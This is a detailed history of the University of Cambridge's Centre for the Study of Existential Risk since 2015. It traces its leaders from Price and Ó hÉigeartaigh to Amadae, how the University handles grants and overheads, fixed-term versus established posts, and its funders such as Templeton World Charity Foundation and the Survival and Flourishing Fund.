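# Leadership, Funding and Reorganization of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk since 2015

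## What is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and how does a Cambridge research centre live on grants?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), part of the University of Cambridge, studies existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilization would not recover. Most of its work concerns dangers that people create or worsen, such as engineered pathogens, artificial intelligence, climate change and nuclear war. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then the centre's executive director, explained this focus in an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funded two of the centre's large projects. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that asteroid strikes and super-volcanic eruptions are rare, whereas human power over the planet is growing.

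The centre has three founders. Huw Price held the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy at Cambridge. Martin Rees, an astrophysicist, was Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society. Jaan Tallinn had co-founded Skype. Price had a secure academic post from which to seek grants and Tallinn had money to give, and these two facts matter most to the centre's later history.

*Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (Feder, 2026) dates the centre to 2012, while an advertisement for a new director (CSER, 2022) gave 2015. Both dates are defensible. The founders announced the centre in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding, as Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged the next year in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*. By then the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), already established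 at Cambridge, had agreed to host it. A first gift from Tallinn paid for lectures, workshops and work on grant applications. It also paid the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, so that the new centre had an acting manager.

Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped to hire a full research team in spring 2014 if a bid to the European Research Council succeeded, but recruitment opened a year later. In April 2015, *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015) still described the centre as a network of people and not yet a physical place. Grants then arrived, including the first large one from Templeton, and the first research staff came with them. 2015 is therefore the more useful starting date for a history of the centre's funding and posts.

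### The centre at the end of 2015

Price was academic director and Ó hÉigeartaigh executive director. CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016) lists one researcher in September 2015 and eight by August 2016. The number in December 2015 was probably closer to one than to eight, because much of the hiring was still to come. CSER's *Four new positions at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015), published that October, advertised three research posts and one for an academic project manager, all starting in January 2016 or soon after.

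The centre's first recruits came from the earlier round of hiring, in the spring, which sought up to four researchers with recent doctorates. CSER's *Postdoctoral researcher*, one of the advertisements for that round, described a two-year project beginning in autumn 2015.

CSER was based within CRASSH. Under the University of Cambridge's Ordinances (its internal law) as they stood in 2013, CRASSH was an institution independent of any faculty or department. It belonged to the School of Arts and Humanities, one of the University's large administrative divisions, and answered to the General Board, a central body that supervises academic institutions. When the University of Cambridge (2015) publicized the October vacancies, it called CSER an "interdisciplinary initiative housed in" CRASSH. In December, a sister centre that had grown out of CSER was announced, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future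 of Intelligence.

### What the University pays for

The University of Cambridge employs research centre staff just as it employs lecturers, but the money for their jobs usually comes from a different source. The University divides its central fund, known as the Chest, among its Schools to pay for core teaching officers, support staff and the general running costs of institutions. According to the University's *Staff Type*, external grants normally pay for research staff, who work with a principal investigator, the member of the academic staff who leads the project. CSER had no degree course of its own until 2025, so for its first ten years it lacked the most common reason for the Chest to pay for academic posts.

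A grant-funded researcher costs the University more than a salary. The University also provides an office, a library and payroll, and permanent academics spend time drafting proposals. Cambridge adds these overheads to a project's direct costs and calls the total the full economic cost. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding Research Financials in the Arts, Humanities and Social Sciences* (2024), a set of slides for its own researchers, put the overheads of one full-time, office-based researcher at £12,355 a year for buildings and £74,984 for everything else, or about £87,000 in total. By comparison, the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor* (2024), an advertisement for two posts at CSER, offered salaries between £45,585 and £57,696.

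How much of this a funder covers depends on what kind of funder it is. The slides give the usual terms:

| Source of money | What it normally pays | Department's share of the overhead money |
|---|---|---|
| Research councils | 80% of full economic cost | 20% |
| Government departments | Up to 100% of full economic cost | 20% |
| Industry | 100% to 140% of full economic cost, or more | 50% |
| Charities | Direct costs only | None |
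| Gifts for research | Direct costs plus about 30% of staff costs | None |

Much of CSER's money has come from funders in the last two rows, which include charities such as Templeton and donors such as Tallinn. On the University's figures, ten researchers on ordinary charity grants would leave the University with about £870,000 a year in overheads to cover from other sources. A government fund fills part of the gap. The *2026 to 2027 grant data tables* from UKRI, the national research funding agency, show £26.1 million for Cambridge from this fund, compared with £32 million in 2022–23. The Chest keeps 94% of that support and departments receive 6%.

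The £87,000 is an average, the University's total support costs divided by the number of people doing research. One more philosopher in a humanities building surely adds far less to the bills, but administrators plan with the average. In 2024 the arts and humanities Schools set no targets for research income. From early 2027 the University intends to show each institution the indirect costs of its activities, and Schools will set targets for what each institution should contribute. A centre that depends on charities will look expensive in those figures, even if its funders ask the Chest for little directly.

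The centre also loses out, because a department with research council grants gets back a fifth of the overhead money, which it can spend on administrators or teaching cover, while a centre with charity grants gets nothing back. If those grants also forbid hiring support staff, no one funds those posts. CSER was in this position in 2016, when most of its grants did not allow it to hire for project management, communications, fundraising or administration, the areas where Ó hÉigeartaigh said it was most short of capacity.

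### Restricted and unrestricted money

Unrestricted money is the obvious remedy. The University of Cambridge's *Types of donation for accounting purposes* classes an unrestricted gift as a "general donation", meaning that the donor has set no conditions, or only conditions that existing spending plans would meet anyway. A restricted gift, or "specific donation", must be used for something narrower. The donor's instructions determine the category, and a department cannot change it by deciding later how to use the money. With an endowment, the donor wants the University to invest the capital and spend the income on a stated purpose, often permanently.

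The University of Cambridge does not count research grants as gifts in its accounts. It tells departments that they should expect a grant to involve a detailed proposal, often a competition and some form of peer review, a defined piece of research, a final report and rules on what they may spend the money on. Departments may not move grant income into a donation account, except for a remainder that the funder has agreed to let them keep. So a centre ordinarily needs gifts to build a reserve for bad years, because it cannot build one from its grants.

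Gifts have drawbacks too. Since August 2003, the University of Cambridge has added a 30% infrastructure charge to staff costs that departments fund from donations, with exceptions decided case by case. A donor funding a post that costs £60,000 a year must therefore give £78,000. When a donor plans to pay for research in yearly instalments, the university releases the budget one payment at a time, partly because a pledge would be harder to enforce than a grant agreement. However, the university's *Donations for Research* allows lighter budget controls on such gifts than on standard grants.

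During CSER's first recruitment in 2015, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in *Postdoctoral research positions at CSER (Cambridge, UK)* that grants had already fixed the subject of several posts, but that the centre also had some "more unconstrained" money and could consider people with their own ideas. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected later rounds to be narrower, because the centre would need particular people for particular grants. A year later, CSER listed mostly small, quick uses for unrestricted money. It could pay for a workshop while the subject was timely, contribute funds to improve a grant application's chances, or take on a good researcher or doctoral student who happened to be available.

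### Fixed-term, open-ended and established posts

A fixed-term post ends on a set date, usually when its grant runs out. University of Cambridge policy normally limits a researcher's first appointment to five years. Under British regulations of 2002, a renewed fixed-term contract counts as open-ended after four years, unless the employer had an objective reason to keep it fixed. Cambridge normally moves researchers to open-ended contracts on renewal in any case.

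An open-ended contract has no end date, but it may contain a funding clause, which records how long the money for the post will last. The researcher's job then still depends on the next grant. For fixed-term contracts of a year or more, the personnel office alerts the head of department about six months before the end date, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ending fixed term contracts*, and the University offers help with finding another post.

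Permanence in the stronger sense belongs mainly to established posts. The University of Cambridge's *Established and unestablished staff* defines these as offices created by the Statutes or Ordinances, with their own procedures for discipline and dismissal and with funding that is secure for as long as the holder's appointment lasts. Neither seniority nor length of service changes a post from one kind to the other, so somebody could do research at Cambridge for fifteen years on successive grants and remain unestablished.

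A lecturer's job title partly indicates whether the post is established. At the most junior grade, an established lecturer is a "University Assistant Professor" and an unestablished one is an "Assistant Professor". The two teaching posts that CSER advertised in 2024 had the second title and a term of four years. To create an established post, a centre of this kind therefore needs funding with no end date, which in practice means an endowment or a lasting commitment from the Chest.

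### Boards and directors

A research centre's management committee is responsible for its money and staff. Under the 2013 Ordinances, CRASSH's committee included the heads of two Schools, one of whom chaired it, and six members appointed by the General Board. It had to meet at least once a term, administer the funds, supervise the staff, and send the General Board yearly estimates and a report. CSER also acquired its own Management Board. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk* lists the economist Partha Dasgupta as its chair, and CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report* is the public version of a report that staff prepared for the board.

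An advisory board offers expertise and lends its members' reputations, but it does not normally control a budget. By 2013, two years before the centre had a research team, CSER's board included Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers. CSER's staff list from January 2025 named its own director and deputy director as members of the board. By then, the centre was part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which had its own manager.

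The leaders' titles reflect the same shortage of permanent money. An academic director is usually a professor paid from elsewhere who gives the centre intellectual direction and standing within the University. An executive director works for the centre, hiring staff, raising funds and overseeing projects. The split was visible in that first recruitment round, when a reader of the announcement asked what sort of researcher the centre wanted and who would supervise the work. Price replied about disciplines, journals and careers, while Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote at length about funding and supervision arrangements.

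This arrangement lets a young centre benefit from a professor's authority without paying for it. But because the professor has another job, the executive director can end up with nearly all the other work. By 2021 the centre had about 30 staff, and CSER's *Deputy Director (Fixed Term, 3 years)* (2021) advertised for someone to take over day-to-day operations under the executive director.

A single director combines the two roles. In 2022 CSER advertised for a director, a post meant to "develop and succeed" that of executive director. Candidates needed an international research record and proven ability in fundraising, and the duties included securing the centre's "longevity" within the University. The post was initially funded for five years, and the centre expected to pay for any extension through continued fundraising.

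## Who has directed the centre since 2015, and why did each change happen?

Five people have led CSER since its first researchers arrived. Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led it together at first, Price as academic director and Ó hÉigeartaigh as executive director. Catherine Rhodes became executive director in 2019, and Ó hÉigeartaigh later returned as interim director. Two professors from outside Cambridge followed, Matthew Connelly in 2023 and S. M. Amadae in 2025. The centre usually announced arrivals but seems never to have published a reason for a departure, so most explanations have to be inferred from dates, titles and job advertisements.

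| Leader | Title | In post | Published reason for leaving the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huw Price | Academic director | From before 2015 to an unknown date after July 2017 | None |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Executive director | To April 2019 | None; became co-director |
| Catherine Rhodes | Executive director | April 2019 to 2021 | None |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Interim director | Unknown date to July 2023 | CSER appointed a new director |
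| Matthew Connelly | Director | July 2023 to March 2025 at the latest | None |
| S. M. Amadae | Director | Since March 2025 | Still in post in June 2026 |

### Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh

Ó hÉigeartaigh did most of the work to build the centre. Aging Analytics' *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a repost of what appears to be CSER's own biography, credits the "founding Executive Director" with securing the centre's funding, recruiting its researchers and developing its research plans with the founders. Ó hÉigeartaigh was also principal investigator on CSER's research projects, and so was responsible for the grants as well as the staff. Staff biographies tend to flatter their subjects, but this one is consistent with the 2015 recruitment correspondence, in which Ó hÉigeartaigh handled the questions about money and supervision.

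Ó hÉigeartaigh ran research programmes at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2011 to 2015. In 2015 he also helped to develop two further centres for research on artificial intelligence, including the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI).

Senior academics gave the centre much of its intellectual direction without running it. In the interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Ó hÉigeartaigh called the founders advisers and linked each to a subject. Martin Rees was especially worried about biological weapons. Price and Jaan Tallinn, along with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had raised the concern that people might be unable to control very capable AI systems. The economist Partha Dasgupta and the conservation scientist William Sutherland guided the work on the loss of species.

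Price's title as academic director of CSER is well documented, but the date the role ended is not. CSER (2017) used the title in its account of a staff away-day that July, when the team reviewed the previous year and a half, planned the next, and discussed the centre's next "phase". By then Price was also academic director of CFI. In a note to *Big Bang, Low Bar*, an essay on risk, Price (2023) dated the CFI directorship from 2016 to 2021 but gave no dates for the one at CSER.

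Other documents narrow the range a little. When CSER set out changes to its management team in September 2019, the five people it named did not include Price, although Price had helped lead two workshops for the centre that summer. By October 2023, Price was an emeritus professor at both Cambridge and Bonn and listed the CSER post as a former one. Retirement from the Cambridge chair is the obvious explanation for leaving the post. The arrangement depended on a professor whose salary came from elsewhere, so it could not easily continue after that professor's job ended. CSER does not appear to have appointed another academic director.

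### Catherine Rhodes, 2019 to 2021

Rhodes became executive director in April 2019. Some online sources give the date as April 2020, but CSER reported the change in September 2019. The same report lists evidence that Rhodes had already given to a parliamentary inquiry on biosecurity as executive director.

The centre made Rhodes primarily responsible for "leadership and management of the Centre's research and operations". Ó hÉigeartaigh became co-director, though nobody else held that title. SJ Beard, a philosopher and previously a researcher at the centre, became academic programme manager. Haydn Belfield and Clare Arnstein kept their posts in project management and administration. All five already worked at CSER, and nothing in the report suggests that the centre looked for outside candidates.

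CSER gave no reason for the handover. Ó hÉigeartaigh may have wanted more time for research on AI, and the following year's work gives this some support. Ó hÉigeartaigh lectured in South Korea, helped to organize a workshop on AI safety at a large machine learning conference, and recruited a researcher for a grant on types of general AI. But according to CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019), which covers the months just before the handover, Ó hÉigeartaigh was already travelling to AI meetings in Dubai and Puerto Rico while still executive director. The handover may therefore have recognized a division of work that already existed.

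Rhodes had been an academic project manager at the centre for three years before her promotion, according to CSER's *Catherine Rhodes*. That puts her arrival in about spring 2016, so she probably filled the project manager's job that CSER had advertised the previous October. She trained in international relations, and her doctorate at Bradford was part of a project to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. From 2008 to 2015 she worked at the University of Manchester on the responsibilities of scientists and the international governance of genetic resources.

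Rhodes's priorities reflected this background. She contributed to three submissions to the parliamentary inquiry, one as sole author, and spoke at meetings on biosecurity and the governance of new technologies in Lausanne, Manchester and London. She also worked for the Biosecurity Research Initiative at St Catharine's College, a Cambridge group that marked its launch at the House of Lords in July 2019. She was broadly interested in how dangerous technologies combine with weak governance, a question that could connect the centre's separate projects.

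The centre grew under her management. It hired five people between April and September 2019 and was about to recruit four more. CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* (2020) lists three new staff for a second large Templeton project and a search for up to four researchers on a grant lasting until August 2024. It also says the centre would recruit more administrators "as soon as we are able". The centre had also been short of administrators in 2016. Staff wrote the report in February 2020, and when they published it they warned that the pandemic had postponed some events and recruitment.

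Rhodes left the executive directorship in 2021, and CSER published no reason. She kept an affiliation with the centre, but so did most of its former researchers, so this is only weak evidence that she left on good terms. In the same year, the centre advertised its three-year deputy directorship, which covered daily operations, much of what Rhodes had been doing. It is unclear whether the centre planned the new post because she was leaving or because the work had become too much for one person.

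### An interim director and a different kind of job

Ó hÉigeartaigh led the centre again after Rhodes. In a May 2023 notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, CSER called him "Interim Director". CSER does not seem to have announced when the interim period started.

Rhodes had left by the end of 2021 and Connelly did not start until July 2023, a gap of at least eighteen months. Nobody seems to have been executive director in between, because the centre's January 2025 staff list names only Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes as former holders of that title. Meanwhile, the centre had staff to look after and grants to replace. An interim head can keep an organization running, but is in a weak position to make promises to a donor or the University about the next five years.

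CSER advertised for a longer-term successor in autumn 2022, with a closing date of 16 October. The post was the five-year directorship that "develops and succeeds" the executive director's role, and its requirements show how the centre wanted to develop it. Besides a research record and fundraising skill, candidates needed a doctorate and experience of planning and managing research programmes. The director would present the centre's work to funders, the press, steering committees and the management board.

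Merging Price's old job with Ó hÉigeartaigh's made sense once Price no longer had a Cambridge chair, assuming he retired before the job was advertised. A well-known scholar can approach vice-chancellors and philanthropists on more equal terms than a project manager can. But such people are scarce and usually have tenure somewhere. Five years is a respectable offer for grant-funded research, but a poor one for a professor who would have to give up tenure to accept it.

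CSER did not say why it began the search in 2022 rather than when Rhodes left. Money is one plausible reason, because the centre needed most of five years' salary in sight before it could advertise. It announced a director seven months after applications closed.

### Matthew Connelly, 2023 to 2025

CSER (2023) announced on 15 May that Connelly would become director in July. He was a professor of international and global history at Columbia University and had co-directed its Institute for Social and Economic Research and Policy for seven years. He had studied history at Cambridge for a year before graduating from Columbia in 1990 and had since taught at the University of Michigan and the London School of Economics.

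Connelly's experience of running projects across disciplines and dealing with officials closely matched the advertisement. From 2009 to 2013 he directed the Hertog Global Strategy Initiative, which studied threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. He then led History Lab, which applies data science to government secrecy, especially about intelligence, surveillance and weapons of mass destruction. He had also advised the World Bank, the Gates Foundation and the US Department of Homeland Security, for which he joined a team forecasting long-range threats to essential infrastructure. Rees welcomed him and praised his combination of a historian's perspective and long involvement in policy.

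The announcement included no programme for the centre, so the best guide to Connelly's interests is his writing. *Fatal Misconception* (2008) was a critical history of the campaign to stop population growth, a case in which experts had wrongly predicted mass famine. *The Declassification Engine* (2023) dealt with American state secrecy. When he was appointed, he was writing a history of how large institutions have predicted and prepared for the worst threats. His work on failed predictions probably makes him a good choice to lead a centre that makes predictions about catastrophe.

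Connelly entered the argument about AI at once. In summer 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop discussing an AI "doomsday" and concentrate on present harms. Connelly and Price wrote a reply, dated 23 July, and *Nature* printed a joint letter from them that October. In an essay based on the reply, Price argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be to deserve serious attention. So Price had stayed in touch with the centre after giving up the directorship.

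In the May notice, CSER said that Ó hÉigeartaigh, the outgoing interim director, was staying and would focus more on AI governance and safety. By January 2025, however, CSER listed Ó hÉigeartaigh among its alumni, as programme director of AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), which links CSER with CFI. *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, gives the same role along with the title of research affiliate. Ó hÉigeartaigh had therefore kept a formal tie to CSER but was no longer on its list of full-time staff. No published explanation covers this change either.

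Connelly served for at most about twenty months. The University advertised for a new director on 29 October 2024, less than sixteen months after he started. CSER still listed him as director in January 2025, and his successor arrived in March. If he was appointed on the terms of the 2022 advertisement, he left with more than three years of his five-year term remaining.

Connelly went on to become a vice-dean at Columbia, his old university. That may be why he left his fixed-term post at CSER, but neither the centre nor the University of Cambridge appears to have said so, and he may have decided to leave before Columbia offered him the position. The University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*, which described a large gift to the centre in 2025, referred to him only as the "former" director.

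### The one-year post

The terms of the second advertisement, the University of Cambridge's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), offered much less security than those of the first. It repeated many of the earlier phrases, including the call for "visionary leadership" and the duty to secure the centre's longevity.

| | Autumn 2022 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial length | Five years | One year |
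| Extension | Expected through the centre's fundraising | Possible, with no source of money named |
| Working pattern | No option of part-time work or secondment mentioned | Full-time or part-time, with secondment possible |
| Planned start | None given | 13 January 2025 or soon after |
| Teaching | None mentioned | Support and guidance for education programmes |
| Place in the University | Represents research at steering committees and management board meetings | Sits on the Executive Management Board of the Institute for Technology and Humanity |
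| Research and fundraising | International research record and proven fundraising ability | The same |

Two of the differences follow from changes at the centre. CSER had joined the Institute for Technology and Humanity in November 2023, so its director now belonged to a team of directors there. The education duty was new because CSER was preparing to teach its first degree, a master's, and the director hired for 2025 would be in charge when the first students arrived.

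The cut from five years to one is harder to explain, and the University gave no reason for it. CSER depends on grants and may have been short of money, but if it had five years of funding when Connelly started, that money should have lasted until the middle of 2028. Perhaps the funder had tied the money to him, the centre had raised only part of it, or managers wanted to spend the rest differently. The budget is not public, so outsiders cannot check these explanations.

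Speed may have mattered more. The advertisement allowed less than four weeks for applications, with interviews in early December and an intended start eleven weeks after publication. Few professors could resign from another university and move to Cambridge in that time, but an academic already there could take the post for a year, and the University invited its own staff to apply on secondment. These terms suggest that the centre had lost its director sooner than expected and wanted somebody in charge while it decided what to do next.

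Although the term was short, the University still wanted an eminent researcher who could raise money, design projects, oversee administration and make the centre last. Donors take time to persuade. Connelly had discussed the 2025 gift, an endowment for a professorship, with the donor while he was director, and his successor was in post to welcome it. A director with twelve months could reasonably hope to finish negotiations that someone else had begun, but could hardly expect to start and finish comparable ones.

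### S. M. Amadae, since March 2025

Amadae joined from the University of Helsinki in March 2025, about two months later than planned. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* describes her as a tenured political scientist who works on nuclear war, climate change as a collective action problem, and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. Her books include *Prisoners of Reason* and *Rationalizing Capitalist Democracy*. She had previously held professorships at the Central European University, Ohio State and Swansea.

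CSER already listed Amadae as a research affiliate in January 2025, and in 2019 she and Shahar Avin, one of the centre's researchers, published a chapter on how machine learning might affect the control of nuclear weapons. These ties may have helped the University fill a one-year post from abroad within five months of advertising it.

Amadae's record also suited the revised duties. From 2021 she directed a master's programme in global politics and communication at Helsinki, which was useful experience because the centre was about to open its own course. That year she also co-led a €2.75 million European research project, hosted by Aalto University, on new ways of accounting for goods that become more valuable when people share them. The 2022 advertisement had asked for experience managing large grants, but not for experience running a degree.

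The Institute's biography of Amadae lists a second title, "Professor of International and Global History", which describes Connelly's field rather than hers. It was most likely left over when somebody edited his page. The error matters because it makes her position at Cambridge look more settled than the evidence supports. The same page describes her in the present tense as tenured at Helsinki, which suggests that she kept a permanent post there while directing CSER.

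If so, every outside director of the centre has had a secure post elsewhere. Connelly came from a professorship at Columbia and went back there. Price also held a permanent chair while leading the centre, though his was at Cambridge. Only Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes made their careers within the centre while they ran it. Directors with tenure elsewhere can accept short contracts that others would have to refuse, so CSER gets more distinguished leaders than it could otherwise attract. Their tenure also makes it easy for them to leave.

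Nuclear weapons became more prominent in the centre's work under Amadae. In May 2026 the centre launched *Nuclear Weapons, Planetary Risks, and Human Consequences*, a free online textbook that she had developed with colleagues at Cambridge and Helsinki. It is also the basis of an open course. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, Amadae argued that a new arms race was beginning while the generation of experts who understood the last one was dying out. She wanted citizens to know enough to demand more openness about these weapons. A director's enthusiasm affects what the centre says in public and which projects its leaders try to fund next, but it does not redirect the whole centre, because grants determine what many of the researchers work on.

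Amadae stayed on after her first year ended in March 2026. The University called her the centre's "new Director" that May, fourteen months after she arrived, and the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Professor S. M. Amadae* still listed her as Director in June. The University must therefore have extended her term or given her a new one. It does not appear to have announced either, so the length of her current term is unknown.

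### Rees, the deputy director and the boards

Rees has never been director, but he has been at the centre throughout. His most valuable contribution may be the people he knows. Carl Feinberg, the software entrepreneur who endowed the new professorship, was a friend of Rees and came to know the centre through him. Feinberg then discussed with Rees and Connelly how best to help. CSER had long valued these contacts. In January 2020 it used money from the second Templeton project to hire a part-time research assistant, Catherine Richards, whose job included helping Rees use his expertise and contacts on the centre's behalf.

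This is a weakness because Rees was born in 1942, and the reputation he built over a career in astrophysics does not pass to the next director. Amadae seemed aware of the problem when the University announced Feinberg's gift. She called it "a springboard" and hoped it would attract other donations of a similar size.

Staff below the director have provided day-to-day continuity. Jessica Bland was deputy director by October 2024, when the University named her as the contact for the director's vacancy, and she was still in post the following January. If she took the three-year post that CSER advertised in 2021, her contract would have been near its end by then, unless the centre had renewed it. How long she stayed is uncertain. An undated list, CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, also names her as deputy, but it mixes people from different periods, so it doesn't show how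 long she held the post.

Arnstein has the longest documented service in the management team. She was research project administrator before the 2019 reshuffle, and by January 2025 she was centre coordinator, deputy manager of the Institute and secretary to the advisory board. By then she had worked under Rhodes, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Connelly.

Nothing published shows whether either of the centre's boards had a vote on the appointment of Connelly or Amadae. Much of what outsiders know about the changes of 2019 comes from the centre's six-monthly reports to its Management Board. The 2022 advertisement still referred to a management board and to a hiring panel, but CSER did not name the panel's members.

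The advisory board had fifteen members in January 2025. Six of them were founders (Rees and Tallinn), managers (Connelly and Bland) or research affiliates of the centre. Tallinn was also a donor. Price, the other founder, was not on the board. Its other members included Sutherland and Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who had arranged in 2019 to spend about a day a week at CSER. A board like this can give frank advice and make introductions, but it is too close to the centre to check its director independently.

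## Who has paid for the centre, how much, and for what?

Since 2015, funders have announced about $5.6 million for CSER itself, 78% of it from Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) for two research projects. Most of the rest came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that funds work on extreme risks from technology. About 4% came from Tallinn, a founder of the centre and member of its advisory board, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant process through which he and other donors give. The published grants therefore do not suggest that technology money has kept the centre going.

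These shares probably exaggerate Templeton's importance. CSER does not seem to publish accounts, and some of its grants are known only from a line or two of staff news. In 2021 the announced grants would have covered only about a third of the centre's likely wage bill.

### The first donors

Individual donors funded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) before it had researchers. Its *CSER funding update new sponsors* names two who added to Tallinn's first gift. Matt Wage worked in finance and was a member of 80,000 Hours, part of the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Victoria Elenowitz managed an investment fund in New York and had worked with Cambridge's fundraising office. Their gifts paid for a year of workshops, lectures, publicity and work on grant applications. CSER did not say how much they gave.

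The same notice reported that the European Research Council, a public funder, had ranked the centre's proposal, "A New Science of Existential Risk", highly but rejected it in the final round. CSER therefore hired its first team mainly with charitable money.

### Templeton's two projects

The investor John Templeton founded several charities with easily confused names. TWCF, based in the Bahamas, made both large grants to CSER. The John Templeton Foundation, based in Pennsylvania, is older, better known and legally separate. Rees won the Templeton Prize in 2011, a personal award made before the centre existed. People at the Templeton charities already knew him, which may have helped CSER get the grants.

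Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* lists the first grant as $2,744,668, covering 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018. Price directed the project. The team planned to start with a rough model of what people would need to study and manage extreme technological risks, put parts of it into practice, and revise it according to what worked. They promised to produce academic papers and practical guidance, and to make many more academics, technologists and policymakers aware of the subject.

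That is close to a description of the centre's own purpose, so the grant was in effect start-up money. It was also large enough to get the centre started, averaging $915,000 a year. If each of the eight researchers on CSER's list in August 2016 cost £50,000 a year in salary, pension and other employment costs, together they cost £400,000, or a little over $500,000 at that summer's exchange rate. CSER had other grants too, so Templeton may not have paid for all eight. Still, the centre probably depended more on one funder in those first years than at any time since.

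The second grant was smaller. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk*, it came to $1,606,435 and ran from 1 December 2019 to 30 November 2022, with Rees as director. The title echoes that of the failed European bid. The project had three strands:

- new tools for forecasting global risks and modelling the connections between them;
- policy proposals that researchers would develop together with the people who might use them;
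- a wider group of users for the research in government, industry, universities and civil society.

CSER promised papers, policy reports, two books and material for the media. The outputs Templeton lists cover subjects as different as climate change, human population and the use of AI in farming, so researchers had a good deal of choice in what they studied under the grant.

Templeton called the earlier project a "pilot", even though it cost $1.1 million more than its successor. Both lasted three years, so the average yearly cost fell by 41%, to about $535,000. Templeton does not seem to have explained the drop. By 2019 CSER had a team and some other funders, and may have asked for less.

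CSER recruited three people for the new project in early 2020. Lara Mani studied how best to communicate global risks to the public, Clarissa Rios Rojas worked on public policy, and Catherine Richards assisted Rees part-time. On the same assumption about costs, employing them would have used less than a third of the grant, which was worth about £400,000 a year. The rest probably paid for existing researchers, events and travel. None of the three was hired for the forecasting strand, which suggests that people already at the centre worked on it.

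### The fourteen months between the projects

CSER had no listed Templeton grant between 30 September 2018 and 1 December 2019, but it continued to add staff, which suggests that it did not depend on Templeton alone. In late 2018 it announced that it had recruited two postdoctoral researchers, an administrator and an academic programme manager, and that it expected another researcher for about a year to work on food security. Five more people joined between April and September 2019.

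Part of the explanation may be that the first Templeton project continued past its listed end date. At about the time the grant expired, CSER assigned one of the new researchers, Luke Kemp, to its work on spotting future threats. The following June, the centre held a workshop on evaluating extreme technological risks. Funders often give universities extra time to spend the rest of a grant, and Templeton could have done so here. However, CSER also used almost the same name, "Managing Extreme Technological Risks", for one of its four general research areas, so Kemp's assignment may indicate only the subject of the work, not who paid for it.

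CSER also received other funding. A second recruit, Lauren Holt, supported what CSER called the "new Schmidt Sciences project" on extreme risks from chronic disease. The funder was apparently a philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy. In spring 2019 CSER reported that it and the Centre for Endowment Asset Management at Cambridge's business school were sharing the cost of Ellen Quigley's work on how large investors could respond to climate change and the loss of species. CSER also shared a project with CFI, and the researcher on it, Jess Whittlestone, already had a post there. Sharing a researcher costs a centre less than hiring one outright.

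The centre was looking for larger sums at the same time. Two of its staff, Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin, met donors in San Francisco in June 2018. In a report to its Management Board that autumn, CSER described "continued success" in raising money for its next stage. It did not name the donors in the public version.

One success was probably the grant that ran until August 2024. In February 2020 CSER was using it to recruit up to three research associates and a senior research associate. The terms were unusually generous because candidates could come from any relevant field and could either strengthen existing work or start something new. The centre did not publish the funder's name or the amount. Four researchers at £50,000 a year each would have cost £800,000 over four years, or about $1 million at the time, so this may be the largest grant missing from the public total.

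Another grant to Ó hÉigeartaigh and the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo funded a project on types of general AI and their risks, and paid for a researcher, John Burden. CSER did not name that funder in its report either. It also held two "Blavatnik Public Lectures" in the autumn of 2019. The title suggests a sponsor, but CSER again gave no amount.

The centre therefore seems to have relied on a mix of project grants, shared posts and undisclosed donations, perhaps with some Templeton money left over. It had sources of income beyond its two best-known grants, but it is impossible to tell how close it came to running short.

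### Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Tallinn's published gifts since 2015 are surprisingly small. They are listed among the grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which chooses its recommendations in an unusual way.

For each funding round, SFF gathers a group of recommenders to assess the applications. Each recommender estimates how useful each additional dollar would be to each applicant. For example, the first $50,000 might rescue a project, while the next $50,000 might only make it more comfortable. The donors similarly estimate how much they value letting each recommender allocate additional money. A computer program uses these estimates to simulate how the recommenders would spend the money, and the donors can adjust the result.

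The fund designed this process to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, so an applicant's income can depend heavily on which recommenders are chosen. This suits a new group with one enthusiastic supporter, but it makes the fund a poor basis for a five-year budget.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended grants to CSER in some funding rounds but not others. *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists $50,000 for the centre from the fund itself and $20,000 from Tallinn. *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists nothing for CSER, but *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) includes $145,000 from Tallinn. The centre was absent again from the list for the first half of 2022 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022).

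All three grants were for general support and were to reach CSER through Cambridge in America, a US charity that collects gifts for the University. The centre had said it lacked this kind of flexible funding. But the 2021 grant of $145,000 would have paid for fewer than two researchers for a year if CSER had spent it on staff and the University had added its usual 30% charge.

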